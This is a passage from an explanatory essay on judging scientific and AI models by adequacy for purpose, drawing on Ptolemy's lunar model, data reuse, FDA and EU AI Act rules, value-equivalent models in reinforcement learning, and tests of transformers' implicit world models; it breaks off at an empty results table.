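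Anna Alexandrova is similarly modest in the title of a 2010 article, which calls adequacy for purpose "The Best Deal a Model Can Get". Parker cites it to support the point that scientists often build models for rather narrow, local purposes.

Critics may feel that judging models by purpose undervalues accuracy. They could argue that as computers improve, the practical reasons for using cruder models will disappear, and only a model's match with its target will matter. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker agrees that highly accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but expects some reasons for preferring simpler ones to remain, because human minds will still be limited. In any case, scientists have to choose among the models they can build now.

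### What each standard lets a user infer

Truth, empirical adequacy and adequacy for one purpose differ most when someone asks about something nobody has tested. Suppose doctors have a theory that a microbe in the stomach lining causes a certain kind of pain, and that a drug cures the pain by killing the microbe. The theory implies that the pain will stop within a week and won't return for at least a year after the treatment ends. So far, they have checked only whether the pain stops within a week. What else they can infer depends on whether they know that the theory is true, empirically adequate or adequate for one purpose.

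| What the doctors know about the theory | Will the pain stay away for a year? | Was there a microbe in the stomach lining? |
|---|---|---|
| It is true | Yes | Yes |
| It is empirically adequate | Yes | They can't tell |
| It is adequate for choosing a drug that works within a week | They can't tell | They can't tell |

A true theory is right about everything it implies, including everything observable, so truth is the strongest of the three standards. Empirical adequacy is weaker, but it still covers the patients' pain next year. Adequacy for choosing a drug covers neither question. The drug might work by reducing stomach acid, in which case the pain could return as soon as the patients stop taking it. (This order concerns only what a theory gets right. A true theory can still be inadequate for a doctor who can't understand it.)

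The stronger standards let the doctors infer more, but it is harder to establish that a model meets them. The philosopher Gideon Rosen points out that the evidence available at any time fits two hypotheses equally well: that a theory is right about everything observable, and that it is right about everything observed so far. So the doctors can't simply assume that their model belongs in one of the upper rows.

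Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright think it is usually cheaper and safer to trust a theory where people have long experience with it, and elsewhere to build prototypes, allow for errors and keep checking. The doctors could follow their patients for a year and also try to find out why the drug works. If other drugs that kill the microbe but don't affect stomach acid also stop the pain, the doctors have some reason, before the year is over, to expect a lasting cure.

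## What happens when a model is put to a use nobody planned?

In the second century, the astronomer Ptolemy built a model of the Moon that predicted its position in the sky well enough for astronomers to rely on it for over a thousand years. The model also implied that the Moon's distance from the Earth varied by nearly a factor of two, which would make the Moon look almost twice as wide at some times as at others. Observers can see that its width doesn't change that much. This error didn't matter to someone who only wanted to know where the Moon would be, but it did to anyone who used the model to find out how far away the Moon was.

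### Ptolemy's Moon

In Ptolemy's model, the Moon moves around a small circle, called an epicycle, whose center moves around the Earth. At new and full moon, the center is 60 units from the Earth. The epicycle has a radius of 5.25 units, so the Moon can appear up to about 5 degrees ahead of the center or behind it. At half moon, however, the real Moon appeared up to about 7.7 degrees from the center. A larger epicycle would have matched the Moon's position at half moon but made the model wrong at new and full moon. Ptolemy instead added a crank mechanism that pulls the center in to 39.4 units at half moon, which makes the epicycle look bigger from the Earth.

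| | New or full moon | Half moon |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the epicycle's center | 60 units | 39.4 units |
| Largest shift in the Moon's position | 5.0 degrees | 7.7 degrees |
| Moon's distance, in Earth radii | 53.8 to 64.2 | 33.6 to 43.9 |

The real Moon stays between about 56 and 64 Earth radii away, and its apparent width varies by about 14 percent, compared with 91 percent in the model. Copernicus objected to this discrepancy in 1543. But eclipses happen only at new and full moon, when the model's distances are close to the real ones, so an astronomer could use the model to predict eclipses without running into the problem.

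Ptolemy himself later put his models to a new use, working out the size of the universe. He assumed that the planets' regions fit tightly around one another, so that Mercury's begins where the Moon's ends, at 64 Earth radii. In his model, Mercury's greatest distance from Earth is about 2.6 times its least, so he concluded that Mercury is between 64 and 166 Earth radii away. It actually never comes closer than about 12,000 Earth radii.

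He could not have seen the problem from the models' success with positions, because a position in the sky is only a direction. Multiplying every length in the Mercury model by 200 would leave the planet's direction from the center of the Earth unchanged on every night. A model's past success is evidence that it will work for a new purpose only if that success depended on the model being right about what the new purpose requires.

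### Reading the wind from a rain gauge

Bokulich and Parker distinguish *reusing* data to answer the original question from *repurposing* them to answer a different one. Even reuse can change the answer. Astronomers counted the planets around the star Gliese 581 by measuring how its light shifts as the planets pull on it. The first team found three planets. Another team combined those data with measurements from a second telescope and found six. As astronomers learned more about what else affected the measurements, they corrected the same two datasets for noise, and then for the star's rotation and activity, and the count fell back to three.

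The rain gauge described earlier, which read 35 millimeters because wind had kept some rain out, can illustrate repurposing. Suppose that a gauge loses 3 percent of the rain for each meter per second of wind:

reading = rainfall × (1 − 0.03 × wind speed)

The gauge catches about 85 percent of the rain when the wind blows at 5 meters per second. A meteorologist who knows the wind blew at that speed can divide the gauge's reading of 35 millimeters by 0.85 and conclude that about 41 millimeters fell. A second meteorologist wants to measure the wind rather than correct for it. Knowing from another source that 41 millimeters fell, this meteorologist can calculate that the gauge missed about 15 percent of the rain and infer that the wind blew at about 5 meters per second.

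This works only because the wind helped to produce the reading. Bokulich and Parker point out that nobody can use rain gauge data to find the mass of a distant asteroid, because the asteroid had no effect on the gauge. What people can learn from data also depends on what else they know. If the two meteorologists had neither a wind measurement nor a separate rainfall figure, they would have one equation with two unknowns.

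Bokulich and Parker therefore add a sense of adequacy that depends on the user's resources. Data are adequate in this sense if the user could achieve her purpose with them in some coherent way, given the information, technology and skills she can get. Suppose a meteorologist adds up a year of uncorrected gauge readings and gets a total that is off by 8 percent. That is good enough for estimating the year's rainfall to within 10 percent, but not to within 5. If she can also get wind records and a reliable equation for the rain lost to wind, the same readings may be adequate for the stricter purpose. The same data can therefore become adequate for a purpose as users gain information, technology or skills.

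NASA's Mars rover Curiosity carried gyroscopes and accelerometers to help it navigate and stay upright on steep ground. The geoscientist Kevin Lewis and colleagues used the readings to investigate how Mount Sharp, a five-kilometer-high mountain inside a crater, had formed. One theory was that sediment had once filled the crater and then mostly eroded away, leaving the mountain. If so, the weight of the sediment would have squeezed the rock at the bottom and made it dense.

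Curiosity had no instrument designed to measure gravity, but an accelerometer at rest responds to gravity, and dense rock pulls harder than porous rock. By a rough calculation, gravity weakens by about 0.00066 meters per second squared as the rover climbs 300 meters, because it is farther from the center of Mars. The added 300 meters of rock beneath it restore about 0.00034 if the rock is dense (2,700 kilograms per cubic meter), but only about 0.00021 if it is porous (1,700). The two cases differ by about one part in 30,000 of Martian gravity. The rover's drivers could ignore an error of that size, but Lewis's team had to recalibrate the measurements and correct for other influences before using the data. They found that the rock was porous and inferred that the crater had never been filled to the height of the mountain.

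### Why the history of the data matters

Corrections that help with one purpose can ruin data for another. Suppose the weather service corrects its rain gauge readings for wind and keeps only the corrected figure of 41 millimeters. The second meteorologist, who doesn't know this, compares it with her own figure of 41 and concludes that there was no wind. The correction makes the archive more accurate about rainfall, but she can no longer use it to find the wind speed unless the service also recorded how it made the correction.

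Bokulich and Parker compare the history of a dataset to a family tree. Researchers produce different branches by smoothing the data, discarding extreme values or correcting for different influences, and later users inherit those choices. A user who knows the original purpose can guess which errors the collectors took care to avoid and which they may have let through. Bokulich and Parker cite Zimmermann, who studied ecologists and found that researchers who use other people's data are well aware of this. Bokulich and Parker recommend storing a record of the purpose and processing with the data.

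A similar record would help with models. Someone reusing the climate models discussed earlier would want to know which observations the modelers had tuned them to, because a match with those observations may be weaker evidence than it looks.

### Makers and users who never meet

The people who make a dataset are often not the ones who use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that this separation can keep adequacy for purpose from being a good tool for evaluating data. Wallis's example is the software that processes data in microbiome research, the study of the microbes that live together in places such as the human gut. Wallis also proposes distinguishing three meanings of "data model".

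In a hypothetical case, a laboratory sequences DNA from patients' guts to compare the overall variety of bacteria in two groups. Its software deletes any sequence that appears fewer than ten times in a sample, since many of these are copying errors. Years later, another researcher downloads the resulting table of counts to find out which patients carried a certain rare bacterium, and the entry for one patient is zero. The bacterium may have been absent, or the software may have deleted its sequence because it appeared only seven times.

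The laboratory couldn't have judged whether its table was adequate for this purpose, because nobody had thought of the purpose. The researcher knows the purpose but can't judge the table either, because he doesn't know the rule about ten sequences. If they had spoken, they could have seen that the table is inadequate.

Missing information of this kind is a problem in the field. The software relies on assumptions about which DNA sequences count as evidence of which microbes, and there is no single established way to make them. *Metagenomics tools employed in microbiome research, 2018-2023, per peer-reviewed publications* (2024) set out to document how these assumptions vary between programs, but had to abandon the attempt because scientists report their methods inconsistently.

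Bokulich and Parker could reply that this is why they want a dataset's history stored with it. If the table had come with a note about the deleted sequences, the researcher would have known not to trust the zero, and if the laboratory had kept the original sequences, he could have processed them again. *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* likewise recommends more discussion between the people who generate microbiome data and those who reuse them.

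The reply only partly resolves the difficulty. The laboratory made dozens of choices and had to guess which ones a stranger would need to know about, and a note is only useful to someone who understands it. Wallis's objection is therefore strong against relying on adequacy for purpose as a working method when makers and users are far apart. It is weaker against the definition of adequacy, because whether the table would give the researcher the right answer is a matter of fact, even if nobody can find out.

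### Is accuracy the best preparation?

If nobody knows how people will use a model, it may seem best to make it as accurate as possible. A highly accurate model is usually adequate for many purposes, whereas one that is merely quick or easy to use may be adequate for only one. This strengthens the objection, raised earlier, that Parker's view undervalues accuracy.

The history of lunar models supports the objection. In the fourteenth century, Ibn al-Shatir of Damascus replaced Ptolemy's crank with a second small circle, and Copernicus used the same arrangement two centuries later. It accounts for the Moon's positions about as well as Ptolemy's model, but in Copernicus's version the Moon's distance varies only from about 52 to 68 Earth radii, which is still too much but far closer to the truth. An astronomer would have had little reason to prefer either model for positions alone, but should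 have preferred the second if he also cared about what he might want to know later.

Parker replies in *Model Evaluation* that her view is for "today's science, not for some imagined, future science" in which practical limits have disappeared. This is a good answer to the claim that only accuracy will matter once computers are fast enough. It is less convincing about unplanned uses, because these are part of today's science too. Lewis's team, for example, found a new use for Curiosity's data while the rover was still driving. People who build or pay for a model now may have to decide how much to spend on making it suitable for purposes that don't exist yet.

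People choosing a model can take a possible later use into account if they can name it. Suppose a town has to choose between two storm-surge models and can't replace its choice for many years. The first predicts correctly on 97 nights out of 100, but only because two of its errors cancel. The second has no large errors and is right on 95. The town may later build a sea wall, which would change one of the first model's errors so that the two no longer cancel. The first model would then be right on only 70 nights out of 100, and the second on 93.

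| | No sea wall | Sea wall |
|---|---|---|
| Model with errors that cancel | 97 | 70 |
| Model with no large errors | 95 | 93 |

If p is the chance that the town builds the wall soon after choosing a model, the first model is right on 97 − 27p nights on average and the second on 95 − 2p, so the second is better if p is more than 8 percent. Someone who judges models by purpose can make this calculation as easily as anyone else, because serving the town whether or not it builds the wall is also a purpose.

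The calculation isn't possible if nobody has thought of the wall. The town could still favor accuracy on the grounds that a model without large errors is less likely to fail in new conditions. But a model or dataset can become more accurate in one respect while losing what a later user needs. The weather service's correction brought the rainfall figure closer to the truth but removed the information about wind that the original reading contained. For data, at least, keeping the original records may prepare people for new uses better than further corrections would.

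### A regulator that starts from the use

Regulators have to decide what evidence to demand before they know all the ways people will use a product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this by tying its judgment to a single use. In January 2025 it published nonbinding draft guidance for companies that use AI models to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs.

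The FDA recommends seven steps. A company first states the question to be answered and then defines the *context of use*, meaning the model's exact role and scope in answering it. (The FDA's term is close to Parker's context of use, but also includes the purpose.) Next the company assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan and documents the results. Finally, it decides whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

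The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug causes a life-threatening reaction in some people. A company wants to use a model to predict which trial participants are at low risk, so that they can go home after a dose while the others stay in the hospital for observation. If the company relies on the model alone, the risk is high on both counts, because a participant wrongly classified as low risk could die at home. The company could reduce the model's influence by requiring another kind of evidence, such as a blood test. If the model is still inadequate, the company can improve it, add safeguards, or change or abandon the proposed use.

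The FDA defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, so a model found credible for one use isn't automatically credible for another. Suppose the drug reaches the market, and a hospital wants to use the same model to decide which patients can take the drug at home. These patients may be older than the people in the trial and take more medicines. The evidence from the trial may be relevant, but someone has to show that it is. This is a sensible way to handle repurposing, but it only works if someone notices that the use has changed.

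### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also relies on purpose. It defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company or other body that develops the system and puts it on the market.

The act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Among the systems it allows, it sets the strictest rules for *high-risk* ones, which include many used in education and law enforcement and some in medical devices. High-risk systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy", but the act sets no figure. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that accuracy here means how well the system performs its intended task, not the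 share of answers that are correct. Providers have to name the measures they use, justify them, and report how accurate the system is overall and for relevant groups of people.

Their main example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. If 2 people in 1,000 have it, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8 percent of the time and useless. The example also shows why the conditions of use matter. Suppose a program detects 90 percent of melanomas and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless moles. In a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have melanoma, it flags 180 of them and 80 others, which may be acceptable when a dermatologist checks every result. In a phone app for the general public, it flags about 102 of every 1,000 users, and only about 2 of those have melanoma. Its error rates are the same as in the clinic, but about 98 percent of its warnings are now false.

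The act also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses that the provider didn't intend but could expect from ordinary human behavior. The requirement doesn't extend to uses that nobody could have foreseen.

### Models without a purpose

Regulation by intended purpose works poorly for models that people can use for almost anything. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them, but lawmakers added a category for *general-purpose AI models* during the negotiations. The final act defines these as models that show "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. A typical example is a large language model that one company builds into a tutoring program and another builds into a tool for sorting job applications.

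Different duties and dates apply to these models. The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings them under the rules | A listed use, or a role in certain regulated products | Ability to perform many tasks | Especially powerful capabilities, which the act presumes above 10²⁵ computing operations in training |
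| Main duties | Appropriate accuracy, risk management, suitable data, human oversight | Technical documents, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | The same, plus testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity |
| When the duties apply | December 2, 2027, for listed uses; August 2, 2028, for products | Since August 2, 2025; models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 | The same dates as for other general-purpose models |

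According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the act directly requires accuracy only for high-risk systems, not for general-purpose models. This is understandable, since accuracy that is good enough for suggesting recipes is not good enough for grading exams, and the maker of a general-purpose model may not know which it will be used for. The act instead requires the maker to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. If those companies choose a high-risk purpose, they have to show that the resulting system is accurate enough for it.

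The act also covers people who change the purpose of a finished system. Suppose a school buys a general chatbot that is not a high-risk system and starts using it to grade entrance exams, which is a high-risk use. The school then counts as the provider and takes on the provider's duties. This puts responsibility on whoever knows the new purpose, which fits an adequacy standard.

But the school may not know enough about the chatbot to judge whether it is adequate. The original provider normally has to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the school would be like the researcher with the bacteria table, who knew what he wanted to find out but not how the laboratory had processed the data. If the school can't get the information elsewhere, it should not use the chatbot to grade the exams.

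## How close to the truth must a model be to serve every purpose?

Someone who doesn't know how people will use a model may decide to make it as accurate as possible. Mathematicians can work out how accurate it has to be by treating each purpose as a *payoff*, a number for how much each possible outcome matters to the user. A model serves the purpose if it gives the right expected payoff, the average of the payoffs weighted by each outcome's probability. By this definition, only a true model serves every purpose, although many false models can serve any given one.

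### Two questions about one push

Suppose a warehouse robot pushes a box. The box sticks 20 percent of the time, slides 1 meter 60 percent of the time, and slides 2 meters and stops in front of a fire door 20 percent of the time. A false model of the push puts these chances at 50, 0 and 50 percent.

| | Sticks | Slides 1 meter | Slides 2 meters | Average distance | Chance of blocking the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
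| Truth | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 meter | 0.2 |
| False model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 meter | 0.5 |

A manager who wants to know how far the push moves boxes on average assigns the outcomes payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. The true chances give 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1 meter. The false model gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2, which is also 1 meter, because it overstates the chances of a failure and of a long slide by the same amount. A safety officer who cares only about the fire door assigns payoffs of 0, 0 and 1. For her, the true chances give 0.2, but the false model gives 0.5.

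Only the true model can answer both of them correctly. Let a, b and c be a model's chances for the three outcomes. The chances must sum to one, and the manager and the officer each add a condition:

a + b + c = 1

b + 2c = 1

c = 0.2

The last line gives c, the middle line then gives b = 0.6, and the top line gives a = 0.2. Without the officer's condition, any model that makes sticking and sliding 2 meters equally likely would pass, including one with chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

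The officer's question helps because it is of a different kind. Suppose the manager also wants to know what customers will pay on average for moving a box, at 10 euros plus 3 euros per meter. The possible payments are 10, 13 and 16 euros, and the average is 13 euros under both the truth and the false model. More questions of this type would not expose the false model, since their answers depend only on the average distance. In general, fixing all the chances in a model of n outcomes takes the answers to n − 1 questions, none of which can be calculated from the others.

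Even a new question may not help much if people can only check the answers roughly. Suppose a third user's payoffs are 0, 1 and 2.1. The true expected payoff is 1.02, and subtracting the manager's answer leaves 0.02, which is 0.1 × c, so c = 0.2 again. But if each answer may be off by 0.01, the difference could be anything from 0 to 0.04, and c anything from 0 to 0.4.

### Value equivalence

Most robots have to plan more than one push ahead. In *reinforcement learning*, engineers train an AI system by rewarding it for what it does, and some of these systems use a world model to plan. For each state of the environment and each action, the model gives the expected reward and the chances of moving to every other state. Researchers describe the planning with three ideas:

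- A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.
- A policy's *value function* gives, for each state, the total reward that a system following the policy can expect from then on. Later rewards count for less.
- A policy's *Bellman operator* is a single step of the planning calculation. It starts from some number v for each state, such as a guess at the state's value, and produces a new one.

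The step is

new v(state) = expected reward + γ × expected v(next state)

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. If a planner repeats this step, v approaches the policy's value function, whatever the starting guess.

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues call two models *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if this step gives the same result in both models for every policy and every function in those sets. A function here is any list of numbers v, one for each state. For the push, let the immediate reward be 0 and γ be 0.9. With the manager's function, where v is 0, 1 and 2 for the three positions of the box, both models give 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so they are value equivalent with respect to that function. With the officer's function, where v is 0, 0 and 1, the true chances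 give 0.18 and the false model gives 0.45, so they are not.

Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models that are value equivalent to the real environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that once the sets include all policies and all functions, only the true model is left. They also show how quickly this can happen. Take an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, whose rewards the system already knows. There are 40 combinations of a state and an action, and each needs 10 chances, of which 9 are free because they sum to one. An unrestricted model therefore has 360 free numbers. If it has to match the environment for m sufficiently different policies and k functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, the number left free is at most

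S × (S × A − m × k)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

| Policies | Functions | Numbers left free |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 360 |
| 1 | 10 | At most 300 |
| 4 | 5 | At most 200 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |

With one policy, even ten functions leave most of the model undetermined. If that policy is always to push hard, the model can be completely wrong about what happens when the robot pushes gently. Four policies, each always taking a different action, are enough to cover every policy. The formula doesn't use the rule that chances sum to one. With that rule, nine suitable functions are enough, just as two payoffs were enough for the three positions of the box.

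### One fixed reward

For planning, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, require only that each policy have the same value function in the model as in reality, not that the model give the right answer for every function. They prove that if this holds for every policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. Because the rewards are fixed, many false models can meet this condition, even for every policy.

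One of their examples is a simulated grid of four connected rooms. Their model of the grid gives every policy the right value, even though it contains many diagonal moves that the real grid doesn't allow. The errors balance out, and a planner that uses the model still finds the best route. A model can also be wrong about anything that never affects the reward, such as the background of an image.

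The warehouse robot's false model works the same way. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each meter the box moves, and the task ends after one push. The robot can push hard, with the chances given earlier, or gently. A gentle push moves the box 1 meter 80 percent of the time and otherwise doesn't move it. A hard push earns 1 point on average and a gentle one earns 0.8, both in truth and according to the false model, so the robot correctly pushes hard. The true and predicted averages also match for any policy that chooses between the two pushes at random.

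The match ends when the robot's goal changes. For example, the warehouse might take off half a point whenever the box blocks the fire door. Or, to make the robot more predictable, it might take off half the variance (the average squared gap between the distance moved and its mean).

| Goal | Hard push, truth | Hard push, false model | Gentle push, truth and false model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
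| Average distance, less 0.5 if the box blocks the door | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Average distance, less half the variance | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

A hard push is still best for both new goals, but a robot that plans with the false model will push gently. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result that the third row illustrates: these models guarantee the best plan only when the goal depends only on the expected total reward. A model that gets the whole spread of possible totals right for every policy is enough to plan for any attitude to risk. Such a model is impractical to learn, so Kastner and colleagues also offer a weaker condition that lets designers choose in advance which kinds of caution the model should support.

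Designers already build models to predict only what matters for their purpose. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi better than any human, plans with a model trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, but not the next position. The model behind *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals, doesn't have to match future states either, as long as its predictions have the right value.

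In practice, training enforces the match only for policies that the system has tried. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero on a pole-balancing task, a simulated moon landing and the video game Breakout. The model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and its accuracy fell the more a policy differed from the one used to collect the data. This limited how much the system could improve by planning, although its search favored moves for which the model was more accurate. Grimm and colleagues (2021) had tried one remedy, checking the model against policies from earlier in training as well, and it improved MuZero's typical score on 57 Atari games.

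### Every reward and every policy

If the reward can be anything, the freedom to use a false model disappears. Take a policy and let P be the table of true chances of moving from each state to each other state when the system follows it. Let Q be the model's table, and assume that the model has the rewards r right. If the policy's value function V is the same in both, then

V = r + γPV and V = r + γQV, so PV = QV.

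We can make V any function by choosing r = V − γPV. If V is 1 in one state and 0 in all others, then PV and QV give the probabilities of moving to that state from each state, so these probabilities must be the same under P and Q.

Repeating this for every state shows that P and Q are identical. Repeating it for each policy that always takes the same action shows that the model is correct for every action.

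In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) study how many rewards are needed to recover a world model from a trained system. If actions have uncertain results, as many independent rewards as there are states are generally enough. Trying more policies can't make up for having only one reward. For every number of states from four up, they find environments where a single reward isn't enough to work out the probabilities of those results, even given the values of all policies at all discount rates.

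If every action has one definite result, a single reward function is almost always enough to determine where each action leads, because it usually gives every state a different value. A maze with one goal is an exception. The best achievable value of a square depends only on how many steps it is from the goal, so the values can't show which of two equally distant squares a move leads to. A system whose model confuses those squares could still find the shortest way out, but then fail if the goal moved.

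A false model can be adequate for one purpose, but adequacy for every purpose can require a true one. A designer who knows the reward can accept a false model that gives every policy the right value. If the reward may change to one nobody has described, any error in the model's probabilities could matter.

### How wrong can a nearly true model be?

No learned model is exactly true, so it helps to know how much harm a small error can do. The usual measure of the gap between two sets of chances is their *total variation distance*. As *LITE* (2025) explains, it is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the push this is

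½ × (|0.5 − 0.2| + |0 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.2|) = ½ × 1.2 = 0.6

The same number is the largest error that the false model can make in the expected payoff, for any payoffs between 0 and 1. To get this error, one multiplies each outcome's payoff by the difference between the model's chance and the true chance, then adds the results. The difference is positive where the model's chance is too high and negative where it is too low, so the error is largest when the payoff is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. For the push, that means 1 for sticking, 0 for sliding 1 meter and 1 for sliding 2 meters. The expected payoff is then the chance that the box misses the 1-meter mark, which matters to someone who wants to know how often that will happen. The true chance is 0.4, but under the false model the box always misses, so the error is 0.6. Swapping the 0s and 1s gives an error of the same size in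 the other direction. *A Short Review of Ergodicity and Convergence of Markov chain Monte Carlo Estimators* (2021) uses this largest error as an alternative definition of the distance.

A model's total variation distance from the truth therefore limits its error for every purpose. If the distance is 0.01, the expected payoff calculated from the model is off by at most 0.01 for any purpose with payoffs between 0 and 1, including purposes nobody has thought of. If this holds for each of several actions, the action with the highest calculated payoff has a true expected payoff at most 0.02 below that of the best action. In the worst case, the calculated payoff is 0.01 too high for the chosen action and 0.01 too low for the best one.

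The guarantee is weaker when the stakes are high. For payoffs on another scale, the error in the expected payoff is at most the model's distance from the truth multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, as in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021). If one outcome is a fire that costs 10 million euros and the others cost nothing, the expected cost from a model within 0.01 of the truth may be off by 100,000 euros.

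Small errors also add up over many steps. Suppose the box really slides 1 meter every time, but a model puts the chance at 99 percent. For one push, the model's distance from the truth is only 0.01. If a user asks whether all of the next 100 pushes will succeed, the right answer is yes, but the model puts the chance at 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (2024) uses the distance between the model and the truth to calculate limits on the error of long-run plans.

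### Purposes that nobody has

A large distance, however, doesn't show that a model is bad. Suppose the box always stops at exactly 1,000 millimeters and a model always predicts 1,001. The total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, because under some possible payoff one position is a complete success and the other a complete failure, though no one in the warehouse has such a payoff.

Statisticians can leave out purposes of this kind by measuring the largest error over a chosen set of payoffs only. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) defines a whole family of distances in this way. If the set contains only payoffs that change by at most 1 for each meter, the error for the box that stops a millimeter short is at most 0.001. The false model of the push also looks better or worse depending on the set:

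| Payoffs in the set, all between 0 and 1 | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Half a point for each meter | 0 |
| The same, and 1 point if the box blocks the door | 0.3 |
| Every possible payoff | 0.6 |

This lets people measure a model's adequacy for several purposes, but they still have to choose the set of payoffs. A set that is too small may leave out the next user's question, and one that contains every payoff penalizes errors that will never matter. As a compromise, some machine-learning researchers build predictors for a large but limited set of payoffs.

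### True about what?

Even a model that passes every test in this section is true only about the states its designers chose. Grimm and colleagues assume the system already has a well-defined list of states, whereas a real robot has to construct one from its sensor readings. Suppose the floor is wet half the time. When it is dry, the box has a 0.4 chance of sticking and a 0.6 chance of sliding 1 meter. When it is wet, the box has a 0.6 chance of sliding 1 meter and a 0.4 chance of sliding 2 meters. The average chances of sticking, sliding 1 meter and sliding 2 meters are then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, exactly as in the true model.

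That model is therefore right about a push on a randomly chosen day. But for a safety officer who can see that the floor is wet, its figure of 0.2 for a blocked door is half the real chance. No payoff for the three positions of the box can reveal this error, because the model does not include the condition of the floor. It is also no use to someone who cares whether the contents of the box are broken. "Every purpose" here means every purpose expressible in terms of the model's own states.

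Payoffs also leave out much of what Parker calls the problem space. For example, a robot can't use a correct table of probabilities if its computer takes an hour to search the table and the robot has to act sooner.

### Fitting a small model to its use

A designer may also have to choose among models that are all too simple to be true. Suppose a model of the push can store only one number, the chance that the box sticks, and has to split the remaining probability equally between the two slides. Engineers usually set such a number by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the value that makes the recorded data most probable. Since the box stuck in 20 percent of the recorded pushes, they would set it to 0.2. They could instead choose one third, the value that gives the right average distance.

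| | Chances | Total variation distance from the truth | Average distance | Chance of sticking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0 | 1 meter | 0.2 |
| Fitted to the records | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 meters | 0.2 |
| Fitted to the average distance | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.27 | 1 meter | 0.33 |

The model that the engineers fit to the average distance is further from the truth but gives the manager the right answer. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that maximum likelihood may miss a model that is perfect for the intended policies and functions, even when the system could represent that model. They also compared the two methods on simulated tasks, including the four rooms and a game of catching a falling ball, while limiting how complex the models could be. The models fitted to planning led to better policies, especially under the tightest limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement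 Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that a small model can suffice for a restricted set of policies and functions even if it would be a poor general simulator.

In these tests, the researchers used each model for the task they had fitted it to, so the results support fitting a model to its use when the use is known. In the warehouse, the model fitted to the records correctly predicts how often the box sticks, while the other model's figure is two thirds too high. If the engineers don't know who will ask next, they have a reason to prefer the model fitted to the records, because its error about any payoff between 0 and 1 is at most 0.2, while the other model's can reach 0.27.

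## Do AI systems that perform well learn accurate world models?

Engineers who don't know how people will use an AI system may still hope that good training will give it an accurate world model. A system that predicts well enough or succeeds often enough might have to learn how its environment works. Whether this happens depends partly on what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and doesn't require such a model to capture every aspect of the environment. Researchers have mostly avoided the ambiguity by training small systems in fully known environments, such as a street map or a simulated solar system.

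### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was a list of the starting intersection, the destination, and a compass direction for every move. The networks never saw a map and learned only to predict the next item. The researchers took the start and end points from city records and generated the routes in three ways: shortest paths, shortest paths with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks.

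All the networks did very well on the usual tests. Given new pairs of intersections, they produced valid routes 96 to 99 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. Almost every turn they predicted was legal.

But a program can make legal moves with almost no information about the game. In one of the paper's examples, two players drop disks into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice, so a program that picks columns at random, without using the board position, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

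Vafa and colleagues added two stricter tests. The first checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The second checks whether, after two routes that lead to different places, it identifies the continuations that are possible from one but not the other. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on both. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones that kept the destination reachable.

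| Training routes | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 10 percent of turns | Valid routes, detours at 75 percent of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
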